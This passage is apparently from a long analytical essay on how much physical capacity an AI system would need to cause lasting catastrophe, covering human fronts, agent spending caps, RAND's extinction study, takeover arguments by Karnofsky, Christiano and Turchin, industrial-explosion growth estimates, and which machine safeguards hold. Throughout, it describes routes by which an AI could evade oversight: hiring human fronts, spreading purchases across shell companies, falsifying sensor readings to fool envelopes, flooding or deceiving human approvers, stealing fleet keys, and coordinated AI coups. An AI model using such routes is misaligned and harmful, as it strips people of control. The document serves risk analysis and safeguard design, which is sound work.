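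These two limits do not stop an AI system from using a stranger's account. Identity checks are meant to do that, and they are much harder to pass than the checks on a social media account, where an agent can invent as many people as it likes. But a person hired as a front can use their own identity papers. Four of the adverts on RentAHuman sought people to stand in for somebody else, at a median of $60 an hour.

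A beneficial owner is the person who really owns or controls a company, even if someone else's name is on its documents. Britain requires its companies to name anyone with more than 25% of the shares or votes, and since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity. In the United States, the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025 from reporting their owners to a federal register. Even strict registers are designed on the assumption that a human ultimately controls each company. If an AI system controlled a company through a human front who owned all the shares, the register would contain no false name, but investigators would have a person to question.

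Licences also cover what the buyer wants to do, so they depend less on who the buyer is. In the United States, anyone who buys explosives needs a federal licence or permit. In the European Union, sellers must report within 24 hours any suspicious order for certain chemicals that can be made into explosives. Before a ship can trade lawfully, a flag state must register it and inspectors must certify it.

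A customer who hires a ship can rely on the owner's registration and certificates, so ship licences do little to check the customer. American launch licensing is stricter because the authorities also review what the customer is sending up. However, the satellite company Swarm got round an American refusal by launching on an Indian rocket.

### A thousand agents with $500 each

Suppose a company gives each of its purchasing agents a card with a limit of $500 a day. The limit looks cautious, and for one agent it is. With 1,000 agents, the total is:

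1,000 × $500 = $500,000 a day

One day's spending, $500,000, would hire 33 medium-sized freighters for a day at $15,000 each. Ten days' spending, $5 million, could buy a large power transformer. Each agent would still be within its own spending limit. Software agents are also easy to copy, so their number and total spending could grow without anyone deciding to raise the budget.

A limit on total spending solves this part of the problem. If all the agents draw on one account with a cap of $20,000 a day, they can spend 4% as much, however many there are. American banks already follow a similar rule for cash. They must report a customer's cash transactions when these add up to more than $10,000 in a day, even if each one is smaller. Deliberately splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A comparable rule for AI agents would have to add up spending by owner instead of by card.

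A cap on total spending still leaves enough for a crane, a trailer and a few days in a warehouse, so the company also has to limit what the agent can buy. An agent that buys office supplies has no reason to hire a crane, and the payment system can refuse the order whatever the price. Somebody should also review the purchases together. A crane, a heavy trailer and a road permit are normal for a construction firm, but they look like preparation for a theft if they are all for the quay where another company's transformers are about to land.

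The owner of the agents can see that pattern if every payment goes through its accounts. The crane company and the trailer company each see only their own part. If the system spreads the work over several front companies with different banks, perhaps nobody will see the whole pattern.

Many small purchases give people more chances to become suspicious. If each of 200 purchases had an independent 2% chance of alerting somebody, the chance of at least one alert would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The real chance could be much lower, because if one purchase looks ordinary enough to go unnoticed, similar ones will tend to go unnoticed too. A suspicious seller may also turn down the order without telling anyone.

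### What does a business lose when every purchase waits for a person?

The safest rule would be to have a person approve everything. Suppose a company's AI agents place 400 orders a day and each approval takes three minutes. That is 20 hours of work a day, enough for two or three full-time employees. At $40 an hour, each approval costs $2.

The delay can cost more than the approvers' wages. If orders arrive evenly around the clock and the approvers all work the same eight hours each day, two-thirds of the orders arrive outside working hours and wait eight hours on average. The average wait across all orders is about 5 hours 20 minutes. That would hardly matter for a shipment of candles, but a freighter hired at $15,000 a day would waste over $3,300 waiting that long for someone to approve its fuel. Project Vend had a mild version of this problem, since the checks that made Claudius more reliable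 also led to higher prices and longer waits.

A company that considered only its own losses would check an order when its price, multiplied by the chance that it was bad, exceeded the cost of checking. If a check costs $2 and one order in 1,000 is bad, the company would check only orders above $2,000. This calculation leaves out harm to everybody else. A $300 order for a dangerous chemical would go unchecked, so the company would need a separate rule for dangerous goods, and governments can't let the company set that rule based only on its own finances.

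People also check less well when they have too much to check. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats human judgement as a scarce resource and recommends experiments with planted errors to measure how many an approver catches when tired or busy. Andon Labs calls safety from human approval "a mirage" in its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*. The company has an interest in saying so, because it wants to build organisations that run without such approval. An experiment by its own partner offers some evidence against this claim, since people stopped the onion contract and the $10-an-hour job when two AI agents had not. But those people were curious colleagues watching one fridge, and someone approving hundreds of requests a day would probably have missed the onion contract.

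A business can avoid most of the review time by sending people only orders that involve large payments, new suppliers or restricted goods, or that fall outside the agent's task. If that left 20 of 400 daily orders, an approver could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in five rather than 20 hours.

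## How much physical capacity would a lasting catastrophe require?

An AI system may need very little machinery to do great harm once, but it needs far more to stop people from recovering, because people repair what breaks and the system has to keep its own computers running in the meantime.

### Four levels of harm

The word "catastrophe" covers at least four outcomes, and they demand very different things of an AI system.

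| Level | Meaning | Machines and labour | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local disaster | Death or destruction in one place that outside help can reach | One machine or a few, for minutes or hours | None |
| Prolonged regional disruption | Millions of people lack something essential, such as electricity, for months | Many machines at once, or a few that can wreck equipment that is slow to replace | Little, unless the attack has to continue |
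| Permanent loss of human control | People survive but can never again overrule or switch off the AI systems in charge | Enough force or influence to defeat every attempt to retake control, and workers of some kind | Electricity, chips and repairs indefinitely, from people or robots |
| Extinction | Nobody is left | A way to reach every inhabited place | None if the system doesn't need to survive, otherwise everything, from robots alone |

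The Halifax explosion and the collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge were local disasters. A regional disruption is harder to cause because crews keep repairing the damage. In a hypothetical example, if an AI system disabled 40 electrical substations in one night and crews could restore five a week, everything would work again after eight weeks. To keep 40 substations out of service for a year, the system would have to disable another five every week, each time by a method that the owners had not yet blocked. It could avoid most of that work by destroying large transformers, which are slow to replace.

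Permanent control and extinction are separate problems for an AI system. It could rule people indefinitely without being able to kill them all, as long as someone kept its power stations running. It could also, in principle, kill everyone and then stop working when the power failed.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025, a RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the team and also RAND's study of robot fleets, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They reasoned that people are too numerous, adaptable and scattered for AI to kill them all. They studied only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether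 it would try.

The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough, even if an AI system could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

A pandemic was a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that engineered diseases could probably come close to 100% lethality. The system's main obstacle would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off.

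Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, perhaps near the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere habitable. That is less than the world's yearly production of plastic, but making it would still be a huge industrial operation. If one large chemical plant could make a million tonnes a year, 30 plants would have to run for ten years, undetected by international monitors, to make 300 million tonnes.

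Vermeer lists four things that an AI system would need in order to succeed:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The last is necessary because society would collapse before everybody was dead, and the system would then have to pursue the survivors without society's power stations and factories. He thinks somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without intending to.

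Requiring that an AI have extinction as its objective is too strict as a general rule. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would kill people only to get their land and materials. Vermeer's claim that extinction could not happen by accident is sound for the three scenarios his team studied, but they did not study an industry that grew until it left people no room.

### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND should have studied an AI takeover rather than extinction. It argued that those who seize power rarely kill all their subjects, and instead show enough strength to make resistance seem pointless and then rule. An AI system that did this would have unlimited time to cause extinction by any method, so a plan too slow for RAND's scenarios might still work. The Observatory also saw no reason why an advanced system would limit itself to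 the three methods RAND examined.

Its main example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or one for every 7,800 of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants. The country then surrendered. The figure leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the five-day invasion. It also doesn't account for the German army, which was already in the country and threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Although the example shows that conquest can succeed with few deaths, it doesn't show that few machines are enough.

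Allied armies ended the occupation five years later. An AI system that had taken over the whole world would face no outside army, which is a good reason to treat loss of control as seriously as extinction. RAND's finding that killing everyone would be very hard therefore gives little reassurance about loss of control.

A system that plans to rule for centuries still has to keep its chips and power supply working for that long. Unlike RAND's attacker, it can use human workers until it has built replacements for them.

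### Could millions of AI workers get themselves bodies?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he imagines the first AI system that can do anything a person can do from a computer. Training it takes so much computing power that the same computers could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money and rent more computers to run even more copies.

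People could still switch off the computers running the AI's copies, so the copies would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and build robots safely. People whom the copies had deceived, threatened or promised a reward could rent the property in their own names. The copies could then build factories and weapons there until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries today. Governments might not understand the site's full purpose until it was too late to stop the copies.

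Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the AI systems want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate with one another. Under that assumption, his argument from numbers is strong for desk work. Several hundred million remote workers could design a factory very quickly, but they could not do the physical work of building it.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks Karnofsky's argument fails at this step. He grants the AI system a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, then asks how it would build an army. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. The factory would also need many skilled workers, some of whom would work out what they were making and tell the government.

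Lee considers whether the system could get round this by building its factories on a deserted Pacific island or by using small secret workshops around the world. On the island, it would first have to build a port and an airport, which could take years, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. The workshops could make a lot of small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment that they cannot make.

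His objection is convincing against a secret army, but less convincing against robots that companies want anyway. A firm planning to make 100,000 warehouse robots would probably get its permit, and its staff would have nothing to report. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. He also suggests that the systems could work with unwitting people to build hidden access into robots on the production line. The systems would then have to tamper with the robots' design, but they wouldn't need a hidden factory.

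Staff might not notice a change of purpose in a business that software already directs. A reader of Understanding AI gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where people pick and pack goods on a computer's instructions. An AI system that took over the computer could send any of the warehouse's stock anywhere. But it could send nothing else, and Amazon's customers and accountants would eventually notice the missing goods.

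### Who would mend the power lines?

The futurist Alexey Turchin argues that an AI system can't kill everyone and keep running unless it first has robots to replace them. Its computers need constant electricity, so if people died before the robots could run the power stations, the system would stop soon afterward. A system that started a nuclear war too early would also destroy the factories that made its chips.

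Turchin describes a route that needs neither superintelligence nor new physics. An AI system gains control of one country through human politicians, builds robots that build more robots, and attacks the rest of humanity only at the end. He expects chip factories to be the hardest part and thinks the robot industry would have to grow almost as large as the world economy. The industry would be hard to hide and open to attack until it reached that size. He guesses that building it might take about a year. That looks far too short, because even economists and physicists who expect very fast growth think an automated economy would need about a year just to double.

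Microscopic machines that copy themselves could avoid these problems, because an AI system might build them quickly and in secret. Turchin acknowledges that many people consider such machines unlikely, so he looked for a route that didn't depend on them.

If people disappeared before robots could take over their work, a small group of machines might keep running for decades on solar power and salvaged equipment. As an invented example, if a data centre lost 5% of its remaining servers each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) would still work after ten years. The public electricity supply would probably fail much sooner, because storms bring down lines and many power stations need regular fuel, but solar panels can last for 25 to 30 years. A few robots might build more from old cars and spare motors, although each generation would probably be less reliable than the last. New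 chips would be the hardest part to make. Nobody has tested such a recovery, even on a small scale.

Lee made a similar point about repairs while people are still alive, writing that few if any robots could mend overhead power lines or underground cables, or replace failing servers. General-purpose models were clumsy in the robot tests of 2026, which supports his point.

Secrecy may not matter as much as Turchin and Lee assume. If robots could maintain a data centre more cheaply than people, the owner would buy them, and so would its competitors. AI systems could become independent of human workers openly, through thousands of ordinary purchases. Each owner would know it had replaced its own technicians, but perhaps nobody would track how many technicians remained in total.

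### When AI systems already run the factories

In Christiano's scenario, people have already put AI systems in charge of factories and much of the work of the police and the army, so the systems don't have to acquire machines. The permits and suspicious workers that Lee describes would offer little protection, because the factories would be legal and the AI systems themselves would check them.

A single misbehaving system in such a world would be a small problem, since others would stop it or alert people. Christiano worries that systems trained in similar ways would share the same fault and act on it together. He compares this to a coup. Each system behaves well as long as it expects the others to defend human control, because a rebellion would fail, but joining in becomes the better choice once it expects the others to rebel.

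Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover succeeds if 60% of the systems join, and that every system expects 10% to do so. Then none of them has a reason to join. If the world came to depend on AI so heavily that 5% was enough, the same expectation would give every system a reason to join, even though the systems' goals hadn't changed. Christiano thinks a war could have a similar effect, because people would find it harder to notice and correct problems.

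Small failures could provide a warning, but he fears developers might draw the wrong lesson from them. If they penalise a system for disabling a server, it may learn to behave, or it may learn to misbehave only when nobody can penalise it afterwards.

Christiano called these outcomes plausible but not very likely, with a probability in the tens of percent. In 2023, he thought people would probably be fine if every existing system trained by deep learning, the method behind current AI, turned against them at once. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that many AI agents can fail together, but about 500 of the agents in that test did not take part, and those that did were not attempting a takeover.

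Lee and Christiano disagree less than they first appear to. Lee wants people to keep control of the physical world, and Christiano describes what could happen if they don't. They differ most on how likely people are to give up that control, which depends partly on how much money people could make by giving it up.

### How fast could robots make more robots?

People who expect an "industrial explosion" think automated factories could multiply much faster than human-run ones. If they are right, AI systems could stop needing human workers within years rather than generations.

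*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages of AI-driven industrial growth. At first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through phone cameras and advising them as they work. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots. Finally, machines that work on the scale of atoms do the building.

By one estimate, an AI system directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold. In that estimate, better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. The figures for workers and firms come mainly from the gap between average and top performers. Nobody has shown that advice from an AI system would close that gap, and an average factory may lack the equipment that makes a top factory productive.

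Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how quickly robots could double in number without human workers. One uses figures for American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of added value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce their own value in new equipment. Better management by AI systems could shorten this to a year or less.

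Their other calculation assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it worked day and night and matched a very productive worker, it would do about $240,000 of work a year:

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

Building new factories quickly would cost more, which raises this estimate to one or two years, but cheap AI labour brings it back to about a year. That is Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate, though they call their work a rough research note and suggest "a few years" at the end of an appendix. For comparison, they note that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high.

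### What 402 industries buy from one another

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) bases its estimate on much more detailed data. It uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. A steelmaker buys ore and electricity, for instance, and a machine maker buys steel. Other tables show what equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all human labour and that production methods otherwise stay the same, then calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce itself.

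A simplified economy with one product shows how this works. Let a be the share of output that production uses up as materials, d the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and k the value of equipment needed for each dollar of yearly output. If all the remaining output becomes new equipment, the growth rate is:

g = (1 − a − d) ÷ k

If a is 0.50, d is 0.05 and k is 0.75, then g is 0.6 a year, and the economy doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.2 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, the technical study behind the essay, does the same calculation for 398 sectors at once, with a table of numbers in place of each letter. It finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together, which contains much more machinery and metal than today's economy.

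Binder finds that an automated economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for the time it takes to build factories. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and has no spare workers for extra factories. An automated economy could build its own workers, and its output would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half of it.

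Binder says that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without making a significant difference to growth. The technical study suggests a larger effect, with the doubling time at today's working hours rising from about 1.2 years at his central costs to just over two years at tenfold costs. Scarce minerals would matter less, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Oil would run short after the economy had grown several times larger, and a switch to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

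Input-output tables have a good record over short periods. In 1945, their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to predict America's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the 1950 economy still had human workers and familiar products. Binder applies 2017 data to an economy with almost no consumer industry and billions of dollars' worth of robots that do not yet exist, so Leontief's success only modestly supports Binder's result.

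### A thousandfold increase

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The time this takes depends on the doubling time:

| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The most recent doubling of the world's robots | 6 years | 60 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate | About 1 year | About 10 years |
| Binder, with construction delays | Under 2 years | Under 20 years |
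| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, with new production methods | 4 to 8 months | About 3 to 7 years |

If the number of industrial robots in use grew a thousandfold, from 4.66 million to 4.66 billion, there would be more of them than people with jobs. But most of today's industrial robots repeat one programmed movement, and even billions of them could not maintain a power grid. Makers shipped 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and a thousand times that number would be about 13 million, too few to replace the workforce of a large country.

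Growth could also speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar think that the cost of a robot might halve after every one to five doublings, and that each halving would double the growth rate. If the cost halves after every three doublings and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each, the three after that take three months each, and the tenth takes six weeks. All ten doublings then take about 5.4 years instead of ten. These projections depend heavily on the assumed rate of learning, and Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on robots.

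Energy would eventually limit industrial growth. One estimate is that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, or about 12,500 for each person alive. If machines released much more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun, the planet would become too hot to live on. An industry that grew that large could cause extinction even if no human or AI had that goal.

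### The slow start

Today's economy could not begin doubling every year even if every job became automatable tomorrow, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition while keeping people's consumption at its present level. It uses energy output as the best single measure of progress, since every industry needs energy and power stations are slow to build.

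If factories took half a year to build and the economy reinvested half its output, energy output would take 4.3 years to double and 2.3 years to double again. If the next eight doublings each took 20 months, the economy would take about 20 years, not ten, to grow a thousandfold.

Robots would multiply faster than power stations because so few robots exist now. In the version of the model where machines run around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The model assumes a planner who directs every investment to its best use, which no real economy has. It also assumes that investment begins at once.

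Factories might employ more people during the first years. Binder expects investors to compete for machinery and construction workers, and prices of physical goods to rise. An AI system trying to replace humanity would therefore depend on more human builders and machinists than companies employ now, and some of them would be well placed to notice what it was doing.

Governments could slow the growth further, but Binder doubts they could stop it. If one country banned the robots, another could allow them and become far richer. If economies with the robots double every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as one that started later, including weapons. A ban would have to cover every country with the materials and knowledge to start building robots.

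### The last jobs that need people

All these timelines start only when AI systems can do nearly every job, and Binder says current systems are not close. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, already require reasoning about space and predicting physical events. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to take longer to automate, partly because recordings of it are scarce and expensive to make. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, now expects the technology industry to create full artificial minds eventually, but still thinks a mind can master the physical world only by interacting with it.

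The evidence from 2026 is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's progress on simulated robot arms supports Binder's view, while its failures on real ones support Constantin's. Price is a further obstacle. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, but only if it worked day and night in place of workers who cost $30 an hour, and no such robot is on sale.

Suppose AI systems learn to do 19 of every 20 tasks. Binder points out that the people freed from those tasks could move to the remaining one, so output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. He expects somebody would have automated the last task by then. His argument is reasonable for work that most people can learn, but less convincing for the most advanced chip factories, where training takes years.

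People still disagree about whether chips would hold back growth. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one commenter thought advanced chip production might be the main obstacle, because money cannot always speed up a complicated industry with long delivery times. The author replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. But the author had not examined the industry in detail and acknowledged that the model might not show a shortage within a larger sector.

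Even if Binder is right about growth, the last task that people still do matters much more for control than for growth. If people did nothing except adjust the machines that make chips, the economy could be 20 times its present size, but a strike by those few workers would still stop the supply of new chips. AI systems that turned against people would have to run on the chips they already had or force the workers to return. But every company that depended on those workers would have a strong reason to automate their jobs. Binder's tables cannot show how long that automation would take, because they record what industries buy from one another, not which workers could halt production.

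## Which limits on machines would hold against a capable AI system?

As long as people design and build machines, they can decide what those machines will be unable to do. Such limits differ mainly in what an AI system would have to change to remove them. If a limit is a line of code, an AI system that controls the machine's updates can delete it from another continent. If it is a steel guard, somebody has to go to the machine with tools. From hardest to easiest to overcome over a network, the main limits are:

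1. Physical design: the machine lacks the arm, the power or the supplies to do the harm.
2. Hardware interlocks: a mechanism makes one action impossible unless a stated condition holds.
3. Separate safety systems: independent equipment stops the process when it crosses a limit.
4. Software envelopes: a program blocks any command that would take the machine outside a safe range.
5. Human approval: a person has to accept a command before it takes effect.

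The difference between software limits and physical ones matters most for fleets. Suppose an AI system tries to remove a limit from 10,000 robots. If the limit is in their software, one update might be enough. If a technician needs half an hour to bypass a switch on each robot, the job takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one full-time worker. The system could pay or deceive a crew of technicians to finish sooner, but the robots' owners would probably notice them.

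The limits that are hardest to remove are also the crudest. No interlock would stop the freighter from sailing safely to the wrong port, but a person who knew where the transformers were supposed to go could.

### Physical design

Vermeer and colleagues apply a computer security rule called least functionality to robots, so that each robot gets only the hardware and software its task requires. A robot that only patrols a corridor, for example, needs no hands. If it also lacks the computing power to run a large general model, it is less useful to an AI system that tries to use it as a body.

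The same idea works for supplies. Suppose a waterworks stores 5,000 kg of a treatment chemical and uses 100 kg a day. If the dosing pump can draw only from a 100 kg tank that a worker refills by hand each morning, a bad command could release at most 100 kg instead of 5,000. An automatic refill pump would save the worker a daily trip but remove most of the protection.

For robots that work beside people, Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, an international specification that lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. A designer can choose a motor too weak to exceed those figures. Many robots instead have a strong motor limited by a setting that an update can change.

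Weak machines can still do harm in the wrong place or in large numbers. A robotaxi has no arms, but it can block a fire engine, and a delivery robot too weak to force a door can still carry whatever someone loads into it. Physical limits can also be removed when a machine is redesigned. If AI systems design the next model, they could add a stronger motor and give a plausible commercial reason for it.

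### Interlocks and separate safety systems

A microwave oven has switches that cut the power when the door opens. In a simple oven the switches break the circuit directly, so no command can keep the oven running. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and at least three died. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained some of the same faulty software, but its hardware interlocks prevented the overdoses. The manufacturer had left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

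People usually defeat interlocks on site, often for convenience. They tape over a switch that keeps stopping the machine, or leave a key in the wrong position, as staff did at the Saudi plant that Triton infected. An AI system with only a network connection would have to find such a lapse or persuade someone to create one, unless the interlock gets its information from the main controller. The system could then falsify that information, which it couldn't do with a door switch wired directly to the motor.

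A separate safety system acts when something has already gone wrong. In a boiler, for example, a second pressure sensor sends readings to a small dedicated computer, which closes a second fuel valve if the pressure gets too high. Engineers usually fit the valve with a spring that shuts it when the power fails, so an intruder who cuts the power also shuts the boiler down. To keep the boiler running at a dangerous pressure, the intruder would have to reprogram the safety computer, falsify its sensor readings or jam the valve. If the computer has no network connection, the intruder can't reprogram it over a network.

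Owners often weaken the separation to save money, by sharing a sensor or connecting the safety computer to the office so that engineers can check it from their desks. Some machines, unlike a boiler, also have no safe state to shut down to. An aircraft can't shut down safely in flight, and a ship that stops its engine near a bridge may hit it.

### Software envelopes

A software envelope is a program between the AI system and the motors that lets through only commands within a safe range. Suppose one has to keep a vehicle from hitting an obstacle at distance d. A vehicle moving at speed v and braking at a steady rate b needs a distance of v² ÷ 2b to stop, so it can stop in time only if:

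v ≤ √(2 × b × d)

With an obstacle 50 metres ahead and brakes that slow the vehicle by 4 m/s every second, the speed limit is √(2 × 4 × 50) = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The guard recalculates the limit many times a second and brakes if the vehicle reaches it, whatever the AI system commands. Engineers call the general method a control barrier function. They define a quantity that is positive when the machine is safe, here 2bd − v² for braking rate b, distance d and speed v, and block any command that would make it negative.

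The formula is correct, but the guard can apply it to false numbers. In each case below, the vehicle is actually 50 metres from the obstacle and travelling at the speed the guard allows when it starts to brake as hard as it can.

| What goes wrong | Speed the guard allows | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 m/s | 0 |
| The brakes respond half a second late | 20 m/s | 9 m/s |
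| A wet road halves the braking | 20 m/s | 14 m/s |
| A false reading puts the obstacle 100 m away | 28 m/s | 20 m/s |

An intruder can therefore deceive the guard's sensors without tampering with the guard itself. Comparing camera and radar readings makes this harder, because the intruder has to fool both sensors in the same way. A designer can also have the guard assume the road is always wet, but this lowers the speed limit to 14 m/s and makes journeys at the limit take about 41% longer.

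The envelope needs its own computer and its own update procedure. If both programs arrive in the same package, an intruder who replaces the driving software can replace the envelope too. Even an intact envelope checks only for problems its designers anticipated. One designed to prevent collisions, for example, would not stop a lorry from driving at a legal speed to a thief's warehouse.

Feng and colleagues want developers to check an AI system's plans against physical limits before a robot moves, and to keep hardware safeguards ready while it moves. Checking the plan first leaves time to choose another one. The safeguards matter because a person may step in front of the robot after the plan has passed the check.

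### Human approval

A person who approves commands can judge their purpose, while a speed limit applies whatever the purpose. But people are slow, and a car at 20 m/s travels 40 metres in the two seconds someone might take to read a warning. Approval therefore works better for plans, such as a ship's route or a day's production, than for individual movements.

Human approval is last on the list because an AI system can attack it using only words and pictures. The system may write the explanation that the approver reads, flood the approver with requests, or falsify what the screens show, as Stuxnet did. Owners can strengthen approval by giving the approver a separate gauge and a physical button wired to the machine, so that the AI system would have to persuade the person to press it.

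### Two safeguards that fail together

Owners often combine safeguards so that if one fails, another will work. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety equipment by how often it fails when needed. Equipment at the second of its four levels fails between once in 100 and once in 1,000 times it is needed.

Suppose a plant has two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together with a probability of:

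0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 demands

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or a badly trained technician. The shared cause strikes with a probability of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures, 0.009 for each safeguard, are still independent:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108, or about once in 900 demands

The second safeguard is then far less useful than it looked. Adding a third with the same shared cause would reduce the combined failure rate only to about once in 1,000. If the shared cause instead accounted for only a hundredth of failures, the two safeguards would fail together about once in 5,000, so the owner would do better to make them different than to buy another of the same kind.

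These calculations apply to accidental failures. A sensor that sticks once in 100 demands does so at random, usually when nothing else is wrong. An intruder looks for whatever makes the sensor stick, waits until the other safeguard is switched off for maintenance, and then causes the fault on purpose. The probability of failure could then be close to 1, even though the equipment is as reliable as before. An intruder who relied on luck could also keep trying. If both safeguards fail together once in 900 attempts, the chance of at least one double failure in 1,000 attempts is about two in three.

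No one can calculate a similar figure for an intelligent attacker without knowing the attacker's skill, patience and access. An owner can still count the different safeguards an attacker would have to defeat and identify which ones require someone on site to defeat them. Failure rates remain useful for deciding how often to test a valve, because valves can also fail from rust.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) recommends that engineers first state the conditions that must always hold, such as "the tank never exceeds 130 °C", and then look for every way the system could violate them, including ways in which each part works as designed. This suits AI systems because an AI system can behave exactly as it learned to in training and still cause harm. The method finds weaknesses but doesn't give the probability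 of an attack. Barrett and colleagues have applied it only to simple arrangements, not to groups of AI agents or systems that modify themselves.

### RAND's nine restrictions

Vermeer and colleagues offer nine example restrictions for mobile robots, two of them on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Restriction | What could defeat it |
|---|---|
| No AGI in the software that controls a robot | A dispute over what counts as AGI |
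| No AGI building or downloading that software without a person's authorisation | A person who approves software they cannot understand |
| No wireless reception except from authorised sources | A stolen key, or an intruder in an authorised control room |
| Limits on speed, range of motion and torque | An update, if the limit is only a setting |
| Software updates only at authorised wired charging stations | A malicious update that reaches the stations |
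| A secure wireless link for authorised human controllers | Jamming, or theft of a controller's access |
| Receivers that obey keep-away signals around sensitive sites | False signals, or software that ignores real ones |
| Wireless shutdown that leaves the robot somewhere safe | Jamming, or nowhere safe to stop |
| A beacon that announces the robot's location and status | Software that broadcasts a false status |

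Limits on speed and torque are the strongest if manufacturers build them into the motors and gears. Allowing software updates only over a wired connection also helps a great deal, because an intruder could not change the software of hundreds of moving vehicles at once. But robots that recharge every few hours might all receive the same malicious update within a day while plugged in, so the company would have to notice it quickly.

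The two restrictions on AGI leave a gap between them, because RAND would let a robot run narrower software that a general AI system had produced if a person authorised it. That person could learn almost nothing about what a neural network will do by reading its millions of numbers, so approval would depend on testing, which covers only some situations.

#### Closing the door and keeping a key

RAND's list includes closing a robot's wireless connections to keep intruders out, but also keeping connections that let people direct the robot, restrict where it goes and shut it down. Vermeer and colleagues allow for both by exempting an encrypted channel for authorised people. This leaves intruders fewer ways in, but if every robot accepts the same key, an intruder who steals it can control the whole fleet.

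Someone who steals the key can drive the robots if the channel accepts steering commands, but can only stop them if it leads only to a simple circuit that cuts power to the motors. The second design is much safer, but it rules out guiding a malfunctioning robot away from danger, which RAND also wants people to be able to do. Giving each robot its own key would limit what one theft could do, but that is difficult for keep-away signals, since any robot that comes near a refinery has to recognise the refinery's transmitter.

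A wireless stop can also fail when somebody needs it. In September 2018, a driver in Tasmania was positioning a cement train by remote control when it stopped responding to commands. It ran away and derailed in Devonport, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's summary of its investigation, *System safety in focus following Devonport cement train runaway and derailment* (2022). Designers can make a machine stop whenever it loses the signal, as Rio Tinto's haul trucks do, but an attacker with a jammer could then stop all the machines nearby. That is tolerable in a mine but dangerous on a ring road, as the stalled robotaxis in Wuhan showed.

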